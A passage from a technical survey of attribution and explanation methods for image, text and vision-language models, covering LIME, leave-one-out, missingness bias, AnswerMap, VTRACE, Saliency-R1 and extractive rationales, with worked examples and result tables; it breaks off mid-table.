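Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of sum as LIME, but with weights chosen to give Shapley values. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a classifier built from decision trees, and this took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

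"Why Should I Trust You?" applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure was therefore a very poor guide to how the classifier would perform on other text.

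LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts of the input it removes. If a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", greying out superpixels won't reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. LIME's weighted sum may also fit the model badly, even close to the original input, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can measure the quality of the fit and report it with the map.

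### Removing words and sentences

The text version of occlusion is leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn and needs one run per token plus one for the complete text. For a model that writes, the usual procedure is to keep its original response fixed and see how much less likely the response becomes. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) does this for AI agents, where the parts are earlier steps in a task rather than words:

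score = average log-probability of the response's tokens given everything − the same average with one part missing

If the average is −0.4 with a step and −1.1 without it, the step scores 0.7. This method is not fully black-box, because it requires the probability of a supplied response. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial APIs usually don't let users compute that probability for responses they supply themselves.

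A word can be removed from a text in several ways, and they can give different scores. Deleting "not" from the review "The film is not dull" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so the score for "not" reflects the new sentence's meaning as well as the loss of the word. Replacing the word with a mask token avoids this by marking a gap, provided the model has learned to treat the mask as a gap. Other methods use a different token as filler. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that overwrites whole sentences with the token that normally ends a text, which seems an odd choice for the middle of a prompt.

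A replacement can also be a likely alternative. ReaGent, a 2024 method, takes its replacements from the predictions of a second language model, RoBERTa, so that the altered text stays natural. But a likely alternative often carries the same information. If "never" or "hardly" replaces "not", the review keeps its meaning and "not" appears unimportant.

The method of Shilpika and colleagues, which averages over all the tokens that could fill a position, has the same property. In their tests on eight small models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the token.

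Their scores can also be negative, which means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. One prompt labelled its two parts "Passage" and "Question" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled response, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score because the model favoured "Sentence" there. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model answered coherently. Negative scores can help someone repair a prompt in this way, but a map of strengths alone wouldn't show which scores are negative.

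For long prompts, removing whole sentences takes fewer model runs than removing smaller pieces and gives a more readable result. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences, using at most 1,000 altered versions of each prompt.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate the leave-one-out scores of all n tokens without running the model n times. If the model meets a condition they call stability, the number of runs grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε sets the size of the error. For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, times a constant, regardless of the prompt's length. They also proved that no algorithm in their setting can do substantially better. Their experiments cover only a small retrieval task, so it is not yet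 clear how well the condition holds for large models. Even exact leave-one-out scores would have the fault described next.

### Redundant evidence

Leave-one-out gives a score of zero to both "awful" and "dreadful" in a review where either word alone is enough for the model's prediction, and occlusion does the same to two patches of a photograph that show the same thing. RISE and LIME sometimes remove both words or both patches together, so they can detect that the pair matters. However, their scores may not reveal that the two are redundant, as the two small models show.

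| Procedure | Each input in the "either" model | Each input in the "both" model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it and keep the other | 0 | 1 |
| Show it alone | 1 | 0 |
| RISE score minus the average over all masks | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, with no weight on the version that lacks both inputs | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, with equal weight on all four versions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For RISE, masks that leave x1 visible score 1 on average in the "either" model, compared with 0.75 for all masks. In the "both" model, the two averages are 0.5 and 0.25. The difference is 0.25 in each model, so heat maps that use colour only to show relative strength would look identical.

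The LIME rows differ only in the width σ. A narrow width makes LIME behave like leave-one-out, while a very wide one gives the same result as Shapley values here. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* sets σ to 0.25, so a version at distance 0.5 has a weight of only about 0.02. The width can determine whether a redundant word gets any credit, but most people who look at a LIME map don't know which width produced it.

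Removing parts in every combination would settle the question, but it usually takes too much computation. A faster check is to remove one part, recompute the scores, and see whether another part that looked useless has become important. In the review, the score for "dreadful" would rise from 0 to 1 once "awful" was removed.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Removal also creates inputs unlike those in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason even if the removed part didn't matter. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50. Depending on which patches they blacked out, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The first two labels fit a picture full of black squares, so the network seems to have classified the mask.

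Predictions across the whole dataset shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", when half of each image was missing. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with what the picture showed. It made little difference whether the removed patches came from important or unimportant regions.

LIME depends on the model's predictions for such pictures. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed barely more than random ones did. The same bias also undermined a deletion test, which couldn't distinguish the maps from random ones because removing any regions changed the predictions at about the same rate.

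Vision transformers allow a better kind of removal. They process an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so researchers can drop some patches and leave nothing in their place. With this method, a small vision transformer kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to the reasonable "sea slug", and its LIME maps did better than random ones on the deletion test. The benefit depends on dropping the patches rather than covering them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that found a brain tumour in a complete scan but answered "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, even though the tumour was still visible. A map built from its answers could assign importance to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis.

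Jain and colleagues contrast images with text, where they consider removing words easy. Deleting a word is easier in one respect because it leaves only a shorter text, and language models are trained on texts of many lengths. A grey patch tends to produce a strange input because it adds an object with its own edges and shape. But deleting a word also shifts the remaining words and combines them in new ways, whereas dropping an image patch leaves the other patches in place. The shortened text therefore tends to be a normal input with a different meaning, as in the review that loses its "not".

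Masking a word also gives the model unfamiliar input. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that even models trained with mask tokens were usually trained with only 12% or 15% of a text masked, and may lose the ability to handle masks when fine-tuned for a particular task. They tested ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers on texts in which every token was masked. The classifiers did worse than if they had always predicted the most common label, as a sensible model would with no words to use.

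Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Their method, MCal, replaces z, the list of class scores for an altered input, with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the predictions on altered inputs match the model's predictions on the complete ones. With two classes, it fits only six numbers. On brain scans, the correction improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP on a measure of sufficiency, and MCal often matched or beat remedies that require much more computation.

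A drawback of MCal is that it corrects predictions towards the original even when the patches cover the tumour and the prediction should change. It may therefore remove some of the real effect of losing evidence along with the bias the patches introduce. Its strong performance suggests that much of this bias is a simple shift towards certain classes.

### AnswerMap

In September 2026, *AnswerMap* introduced a method of the same name that shows a vision-language model parts of an image alone. Showing a part alone measures sufficiency, so a second copy of the evidence elsewhere can't hide it. The method has four steps:

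1. Cut the image into K horizontal bands and, separately, K vertical bands.
2. Show the model one band at a time and ask whether the thing in the query is present, yes or no.
3. Take the probability of "yes" from the scores the model gives to the two words, before it writes anything.
4. For each cell of the K-by-K grid, multiply the probability for its row by the probability for its column.

If a row has a "yes" probability of 0.9 and a column has 0.8, the cell where they cross scores their product, 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with 0.1 scores 0.09. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs, while occlusion takes 65, one for each of the 64 cells and one for the complete image.

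Multiplying the row and column probabilities reduces the compute the method needs, but it also causes the most obvious error. If the query matches one object in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, both rows and both columns have high probabilities, so the map also highlights the empty top right and bottom left corners. The bands can't be too thin either, because the model needs some context to recognise anything. Agreement with the model's own pointing was best with 6 bands each way and had almost vanished with 40. A variant that combines a grid of 3 bands with a grid of 5 also takes 16 runs and is less sensitive to the choice of band width.

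*AnswerMap* reports two tests. The first measures whether the map is high where the model points when prompted to locate an object in the complete image. The AUC is the probability that the cell containing the point ranks above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The second test greys out the top 8 of the 64 cells and counts how many previously correct answers change. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and how they relate. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

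| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 bands | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| AnswerMap, 3 and 5 bands | 0.85 | 52.3% | not listed |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The gap between AnswerMap and attention is large on both tests. The difference between AnswerMap and occlusion is clearer on the agreement test than on the deletion test. On TextVQA, AnswerMap led occlusion by less than one percentage point for the three other models tested, two of which were larger versions of Qwen3-VL. AnswerMap was faster, however, taking 0.41 seconds per map on the 4B model, while occlusion took 1.80 seconds.

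The agreement test is also easier to pass than it looks, because "Where is the truck?" and "Is the truck in this strip?" are nearly the same question, and a consistent model should give matching answers. Agreement shows that the map finds the object, but not that the model used that region to answer some other question. The deletion test addresses that more directly, and occlusion does almost as well on it. Two controls do show that the wording of the query doesn't create the location. The AUC was exactly 0.5 with a blank image and 0.475 with an image from another example.

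The maps helped detect and correct some of the model's errors. On a test of whether named objects were in a picture, the model answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The highest value in the map separated the right "yes" answers from the wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83. Giving the model a close-up of the highlighted region corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on a set of 500 TextVQA questions. But it also made 4% of the right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

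The method requires only the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so it also ran through the API of GPT-6-sol, a closed model. Gradient and attention maps cannot be computed through that API.

### Training a model to understand absence

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on them. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 16 text classification datasets. For each text in half of every training batch, they picked a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens at random. They left the other half intact so that the model wouldn't get worse at ordinary texts.

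It didn't get worse on any of the 16, although training sometimes took up to twice as long and was occasionally unstable on two artificial datasets. They also checked whether the model's internal activations on masked texts looked like those from its training distribution. The activations often didn't with ordinary fine-tuning, but consistently did with the new training, except on a few datasets when every token was masked.

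Madsen and colleagues ranked tokens with several methods, masked the top ones step by step, and recomputed the ranking after each step to account for redundancy between tokens. They compared the resulting drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. The more the first drop exceeds the second, the more faithful the ranking.

| Method | Film sentences (SST2) | Reasoning over short stories (bAbI-2) |
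|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signs dropped | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out looks far better than gradients on the film sentences, but most of its lead comes from the signs of its scores. A signed ranking masks the words that support the label and leaves those that oppose it, which can make the model answer wrongly. Without signs, the score falls from 51.6 to 16.6. Leave-one-out also benefits from using the same masks as the test. The stronger result is that developers can now run meaningful tests on the model they mean to use, without training a second one as remove-and-retrain tests require.

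Their method needs a model with a mask token, which most chatbots lack. They suggest adding masks to chatbots' training or telling a chatbot that parts of a text are redacted, but they tested neither.

Guide Labs, an AI company that Andreas Madsen has since joined, built the idea into a language model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) gives the company's own account of the model, Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to write by filling in masked tokens. During training, each block of text has its own masking rate, from 0% to 100%, so the model is trained on text with any amount of masking. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

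The company defines a faithful attribution by two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training included the kind of altered input that the intervention produces.

Suppose a token has a score of 1.5 and masking it lowers the output by 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.25, the score agrees with the measured drop. If the model had never been trained on masked inputs, the attribution would still fail on validity, because the drop might mostly reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar input. In Guide Labs' analysis, gradients fail on agreement because they describe tiny changes, and ordinary occlusion fails on validity.

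Steerling-8B's token scores don't clearly meet both conditions. Guide Labs defines input attribution as the drop in the output when a mask replaces a token, but it computes the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline. The path between the mask's embedding and the word's passes through blends of the two, but training included only the endpoints. The scores also may not match the effect of masking. If all the tokens move along the path together, as in standard Integrated Gradients, each input to the "either" model scores 0.5, although masking one of them changes nothing. The four interpretability metrics that the company reports concern the model's internal concepts, not its token scores, so they don't settle the question. Masking each token directly would meet both conditions for single removals, but it would require one run per token.

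## Attribution across images, text and long answers

An image classifier returns one score per label, so a user who wants a saliency map only has to pick a label. A vision-language model that reasons before it answers may write hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability, so the user has to decide which tokens to explain. Evidence may also affect the final answer only through the reasoning, which makes it harder to trace.

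### Choosing what to explain

In an example from Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, a vision-language model has to find the perimeter of a parallelogram. It writes that the sides are 23 ft and 16 ft, works out a total of 78 ft and answers "D". A map could explain the token "D", a span such as "78 ft", or the whole response. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, cover all three with one formula for text models:

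F(x; y) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over the chosen positions t

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's original response, and y_<t is the part of the response before position t. As in leave-one-out, the response stays fixed, and F measures how likely the model is to produce it when a method masks part of the prompt.

The choice of positions can determine whether the picture seems to matter. Suppose blurring the parallelogram lowers the log-probability of "23" by 3, of "16" by 2.5 and of "D" by only 0.01. "D" hardly changes because "78 ft" remains in the fixed text and the question lists 78 as option D. A map for "D" alone would give the picture almost no credit, while a map for all three tokens would have to account for a total drop of 5.51.

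Explaining the whole response has a drawback too, since it gives credit to parts of the input that affected only remarks unrelated to the answer. In another of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model identifies a sport as soccer and also mentions a large red figure in the background. Blurring the figure would probably make that remark less likely, so the figure would get credit even if the answer didn't depend on it.

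Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, replaces all the prompt tokens being explained with the token that normally ends a text, measures the drop in F, and divides it among the tokens. It works backwards through the network as a gradient does, but at each step it uses the average slope between the masked run and the original run. In the "either" model, the sum x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5 and each input gets 0.5. Each input to the "both" model also gets 0.5, so DeltaTrace gives the two models the same scores, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do. Its scores are signed and complete, and computing them takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the response's length.

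### Reasoning takes the credit

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how attribution changes when a text model reasons before answering. They gave Qwen3-8B a long text with key facts scattered through it and used AttnLRP to attribute the final answer. With longer reasoning, the share of credit that went to the model's own reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of the input fell from 26% to below 10%.

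The answer does depend most directly on the sentence before it, so this isn't exactly an error. But a person who wants to know which part of a contract led to a conclusion learns little from a map that highlights the model's own last paragraph.

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. It then attributes the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first pass. If the first pass gives 0.02 to a word in the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning as a whole, and the second pass gives the word 0.2, the word's final score is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.2, ten times its first-pass score. The process can be repeated, but they found one extra pass sufficient in their main experiments.

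FlashTrace also handles a whole span of target tokens at once. If three answer tokens attend to the same source token with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, it multiplies the source's value vector once by their sum, 0.6. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the next fastest method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. FlashTrace builds on the scores from IFR, a 2024 method that rates tokens by how much they add to the model's internal states. Pan and colleagues say such scores measure how much information a token passes on rather than its causal effect, so they checked the rankings with deletion tests.

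FlashTrace's lead in finding the evidence depends a good deal on how the test is set up. One task asks a model to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. In Pan and colleagues' version with two links per chain, FlashTrace recovered 70% of the relevant tokens and IFR 14%. When Liang and colleagues reran the task and counted only tokens in the body of the passage, FlashTrace recovered 72% and IFR 81%. Perhaps IFR, the older method, had ranked tokens in the instructions and the question above the relevant ones in the passage.

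DeltaTrace recovered 94% in the same rerun. It also had the best deletion scores of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, although FlashTrace did better on all three tasks that required the model to look up several keys (labels, each with a value hidden in the text). The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which probably helps DeltaTrace. The evidence recovery results are more convincing because they don't depend on that choice in the same way.

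### Summing over every path

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, extends this kind of tracing to images. It starts with a matrix W, in which each entry W_ij measures what token i contributes directly to a later token j. With one layer and one attention head, the entry is

W_ij = max(0, a × (f · u)) / |u|

Here a is the attention weight from token j to token i, u is the whole update that attention makes to token j, and f is token i's contribution to that update before it is weighted by a. VTRACE first subtracts from f the average over all image patches if i is a patch, or over all prompt words if i is a word. A patch's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the average patch. The entry for i and j is a times the dot product of f and u, divided by the length of u. If a = 0.5, u = (3, 4) and f = (2, 0) after the subtraction, the entry is 0.5 × 6 / 5 =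 0.6. In a full model, VTRACE sums the entries over the heads, sets negative totals to zero and averages over the layers.

It then divides W by its largest entry, which gives Ŵ, and adds up the paths of every length:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Ŵ² contains all the two-step paths, Ŵ³ all the three-step paths, and so on. The sum is finite because tokens only influence later tokens, so no path can loop. The number γ discounts longer paths, and its default value of 1 means no discount.

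For example, an image patch might have a direct link of 0.1 to an answer token and a link of 0.5 to a word of reasoning, which in turn has a link of 1 to the answer. Without a discount, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so most of its credit comes through the reasoning. With a discount of γ = 0.5 per link, the direct link contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the path through the reasoning contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.175.

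Following only the strongest path can still miss influence that is spread across many weak ones. Ten paths that contribute 0.05 each add up to 0.5, though each looks negligible alone. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an officer, where the decisive region is his cap and the reasoning refers to it through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by all paths.

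The image as a whole also gets more credit when longer paths are counted. Its share of the answer's credit was 0.7% with direct links alone, 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with paths of up to eight steps, and 8.5% with all paths.

A rising share isn't evidence of faithfulness, though, because the sum can favour early tokens just because they have more paths to the answer. If every link had a strength of 0.1, a token with 20 others between it and the answer would have a total of 0.1 × 1.1²⁰, or about 0.67, while the token just before the answer would have 0.1. Images would benefit because they usually come before the question and the reasoning. Real links vary a lot and most are weaker than this, but the concern is reasonable, and testing it requires removing patches and seeing what happens. When Yuan and colleagues did this, rankings that included longer paths did better for both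 patches and words. The best discount depended on the links, with γ = 1 working best for VTRACE's own matrix and about 0.5 when they applied the same sum to IFR's scores.

### Patches and words on one scale

Even with every path included, a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for a patch as for a word. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly counted two dogs in a photograph. The model could hardly have done this without the image, yet the ten highest-scored tokens under IFR and FlashTrace included no image patches. Many were option letters, punctuation or words from the question.

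A low score for the image could sometimes be correct, since vision-language models are known to lean heavily on text. So VTRACE measures how much each kind of input matters by masking it. It records the drop in the response's log-probability when it masks the whole image, all the prompt text, or both, and then treats image and text as the two players in a Shapley calculation:

image share = ½ × (image drop + joint drop − text drop)

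text share = ½ × (text drop + joint drop − image drop)

Suppose the drops are 2 for the image, 3 for the text and 6 for both. The image's share is ½ × (2 + 6 − 3) = 2.5 and the text's is ½ × (3 + 6 − 2) = 3.5. The shares add up to the joint drop of 6, as they should. This is 1 more than the separate drops combined, and the image and the text each get half of the extra 1.

VTRACE then multiplies all the patch scores by one number so that the image and text totals have the ratio 2.5 to 3.5. If the patch scores added up to 1 and the word scores to 9, the multiplier would be (2.5 / 3.5) × 9, or about 6.4. This doesn't change the order within the patches or within the words. If either share or either total is zero or negative, VTRACE doesn't rescale the scores.

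Like other Shapley values, the correction cannot distinguish a question that repeats in words what the picture shows from one that is useless without the picture, because it gives both half the credit. The three measured drops do distinguish these cases, so it would be sensible to publish them next to the map.

### Tests on visual reasoning

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods on six benchmarks: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. These include geometry problems, university exam questions and logic puzzles. A model wrote one response to each question, and that response stayed fixed. They blurred the top-ranked parts of the image and replaced the top-ranked words with padding, in up to 20 steps, and measured how quickly the response became less likely. They also ran an insertion test, which restored the same parts in the same order.

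FlowTracer, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), is the only one of the seven that is new here. It treats attention as a network of pipes and keeps the flow that reaches the answer. The answer must be in a clearly marked place, and *How Does Reasoning Flow?* does not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning. The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-8B over the six benchmarks, with image patches and words ranked together.

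| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| HETA | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| FlowTracer | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| IFR | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| FlashTrace | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Compared with the best other method on each benchmark, VTRACE's insertion score was 7.1% higher and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. When only image patches were ranked and blurred, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%. VTRACE led on wrong answers as well as right ones, which matters for debugging. It also led in most tests on three other models, but on InternVL3.5-2B, for example, HETA had a slightly higher insertion score for MMStar.

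Most of the improvement seems to come from the paths. Without them, VTRACE's insertion score for patches and words together fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Without the Shapley correction, it fell only to 0.602. The comparison would have been less fair if the correction had produced most of the lead, because the correction uses drops in the likelihood of the fixed response, which the tests also measure. The correction's small effect also suggests that the difference in scale between image and text was the smaller problem, at least once all the paths were counted.

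VTRACE does less well when the written reasoning leaves something out. In one picture of a billiards table, it picked out the important balls but also credited the player and the table's edge, and AttnLRP matched the measured effects of blurring better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that VTRACE can miss regions that the reasoning doesn't clearly mention. This could be a serious gap, since written reasoning isn't always faithful. If a model relied on a watermark without mentioning it, VTRACE would find few strong paths to the watermark.

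### Rewarding a model for its map

If a map shows a model relying on the wrong part of its input, a developer might want to train the model to rely on a different part. Gong, Hu and colleagues did this in *Saliency-R1* (April 2026) by making the map part of the reward.

Their map has to take little computation, because training requires one for every response. It uses the direct contributions of image patches to the scores of the answer tokens, but replaces the attention weights with weights that pass through the reasoning. If a patch has weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to two reasoning tokens, and these have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to the answer, the combined weight is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13. The map keeps only positive contributions.

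Training used 8,080 pictures with questions, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. The model wrote eight responses to a question, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. The reward had three parts:

- 1 for a correct answer;
- 1 for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format;
- the share of the map that lies inside the box, so a map with a total of 20 and 6 inside the box earns 0.3.

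For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The share of test questions for which the brightest point fell inside the box rose from 24.5% to 38.6%. Similar training without the new map reward reached 25.3% and 32.6%, so the reward itself added about 5 and 6 percentage points.

The model also answered more questions correctly, averaging 68.6% over nine benchmarks, compared with 67.1% for the model trained without the map reward and 65.1% for the original model. More than half of the gain from the map reward came from one benchmark, SalBench, which asks models to spot the odd one out in a picture. A model trained with the map reward alone, and no reward for correct answers, averaged only 0.6 points less than the model trained with both rewards. This suggests that the map has something to do with how the model uses the picture.

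However, training a model on its map weakens the map as evidence about the model, because a bright region inside the box is then partly a result of the reward. The model could earn that reward by using the region more, or by changing its attention in ways that brighten the map without affecting the answer. Twelve volunteers rated the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5 and the original model's 3.6, but people would probably prefer the new maps in either case, since people drew the boxes.

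To find out whether the model itself had changed, Gong and colleagues added noise to the marked regions or to the background and asked the questions again. Noise in the marked regions lowered the original model's accuracy by 10 and 20 points at two noise levels, and the trained model's by 16 and 26. This assumes that some column labels in their results are in the wrong order, since accuracy would otherwise rise with more noise. The trained model therefore seems to rely more on the marked regions. Under the same assumption, background noise lowered the trained model's accuracy by 8 and 15 points and the original's by 7 and 15, which doesn't support their claim that it hurt the trained model less.

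Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their map may not be the most faithful one. They justify leaving out indirect contributions by citing earlier work that found them minor, but that finding is hard to reconcile with how much VTRACE gained from longer paths. Their map did well on deletion and insertion tests, but they ran those tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before the new training. A developer who wanted to rely on the maps after training would have to repeat the tests on the trained model, preferably with a different attribution method as well.

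Another difficulty is that the boxes record where people think the evidence is. The leaf under a butterfly may help a model identify it, but training with a box around the butterfly penalises any attribution to the leaf. If a model trained this way still used a shortcut in the background, its map would be unreliable for detecting it, because training rewarded maps with dark backgrounds.

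## Selecting words as a rationale

Withholding part of the input is another way to control what a model relies on. An extractive rationale is a subset of the input's words offered as the reason for a prediction. In the strictest systems, one network selects the words and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone, so the second network cannot use the words left out. When a saliency map colours the text instead, a word with a pale colour may still have affected the output.

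Selecting words is harder than colouring them by importance. A program can raise a word's score slightly, but it can only keep or drop the word itself, so there is no gradient to follow. A text of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible extracts, far too many to try. The extract should also be short, readable and enough for the prediction, but these goals conflict. The whole text is enough but too long, and a few scattered words may be enough for a network but unreadable for a person. Finally, training data usually gives a label for each text without marking the words that justify it.

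### A generator and an encoder

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The generator gives each word in the text a probability of selection, and the words to keep are drawn at random according to those probabilities. The encoder predicts the label from the selected words alone.

They used beer reviews, where the label is a star rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cost of a selection is

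cost = (prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of breaks)

A break is a point where the text switches between selected and unselected words. The first term makes the extract sufficient and the second keeps it short. The third favours phrases over scattered words, which should make the extract easier to read.

Two of the values used in the paper are λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006. With these, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", from the middle of a review, has a penalty of 0.0018 for its six words plus 0.0012 for its two breaks, or 0.003. Six scattered words have 12 breaks and a penalty of 0.009. A prediction wrong by half a star adds 0.01 to the loss. Scattered words therefore give a lower total loss than the phrase only if they make the prediction noticeably more accurate.

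Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, so the generator needs another way to learn. Lei and colleagues draw a few selections for each text, compute the cost of each, and average

cost × gradient of the selection's log-probability

Training adjusts the generator to lower this average. If one selection has a loss of 0.003 and another 0.03, training pushes the second's probability down ten times as strongly, so selections with lower loss become relatively more likely. This procedure, REINFORCE, doesn't require a slope for the choice itself, but its estimates are noisy because they come from only a few of the enormous number of possible selections. The encoder learns from the same sampled selections by ordinary backpropagation.

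The 2016 test used 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect of the beer that each sentence discussed. Precision was the share of selected words that came from sentences marked for the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator and encoder | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

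The generator selected 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for each of the other aspects, about as many as the other methods did. On a second task of finding similar questions on a technical forum, extracts with 12% of the text worked slightly better than the full question bodies.

Precision here only measures whether the selected words came from the right sentence. In a sentence about smell, "the" counts as much as "enticing", and leaving out relevant words doesn't lower the score. The reviews were also fairly easy. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that each aspect often takes up one sentence with a clear opinion, so a generator can find that sentence by its topic. The results are good evidence that the method finds relevant passages, but weaker evidence of which words determined the predicted rating.

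### HardKuma and FRESH

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a gate that backpropagation can pass through. Their method, HardKuma, does the following for each word:

1. Draw a number k between 0 and 1 from a Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers that the selecting network outputs for the word.
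2. Stretch the range, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Replace any t below 0 with 0 and any t above 1 with 1.
4. Multiply the word's embedding by the result.

A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, which removes the word, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, which leaves the word unchanged. If both shape numbers are 0.5, about 16% of the gates are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest fall in between. The values of these remaining gates change smoothly with the shape numbers, so the selecting network can learn using their slopes instead of REINFORCE.

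The expected number of open gates also has an exact formula, so a user can ask for 7% of the text to be selected, and training adjusts the length penalty to reach that target. HardKuma's precision on the beer reviews was 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%, with the largest improvement on palate. However, a word with a gate of 0.4 is only partly selected, and its shrunken embedding doesn't correspond to any word. Bastings and colleagues counted every word with a gate above 0 as selected.

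Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the words with any attribution method, such as attention or gradients.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the top-scored words or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
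3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The scores from the first step don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second classifier makes the final prediction and can only use the words it receives. The table shows F1 scores for extracts of the top-scored words, with each extract's share of the text in brackets.

| Model | Film sentences (20%) | News topics (20%) | Medical trials (10%) | Film reviews (30%) | Reading questions (20%) |
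|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
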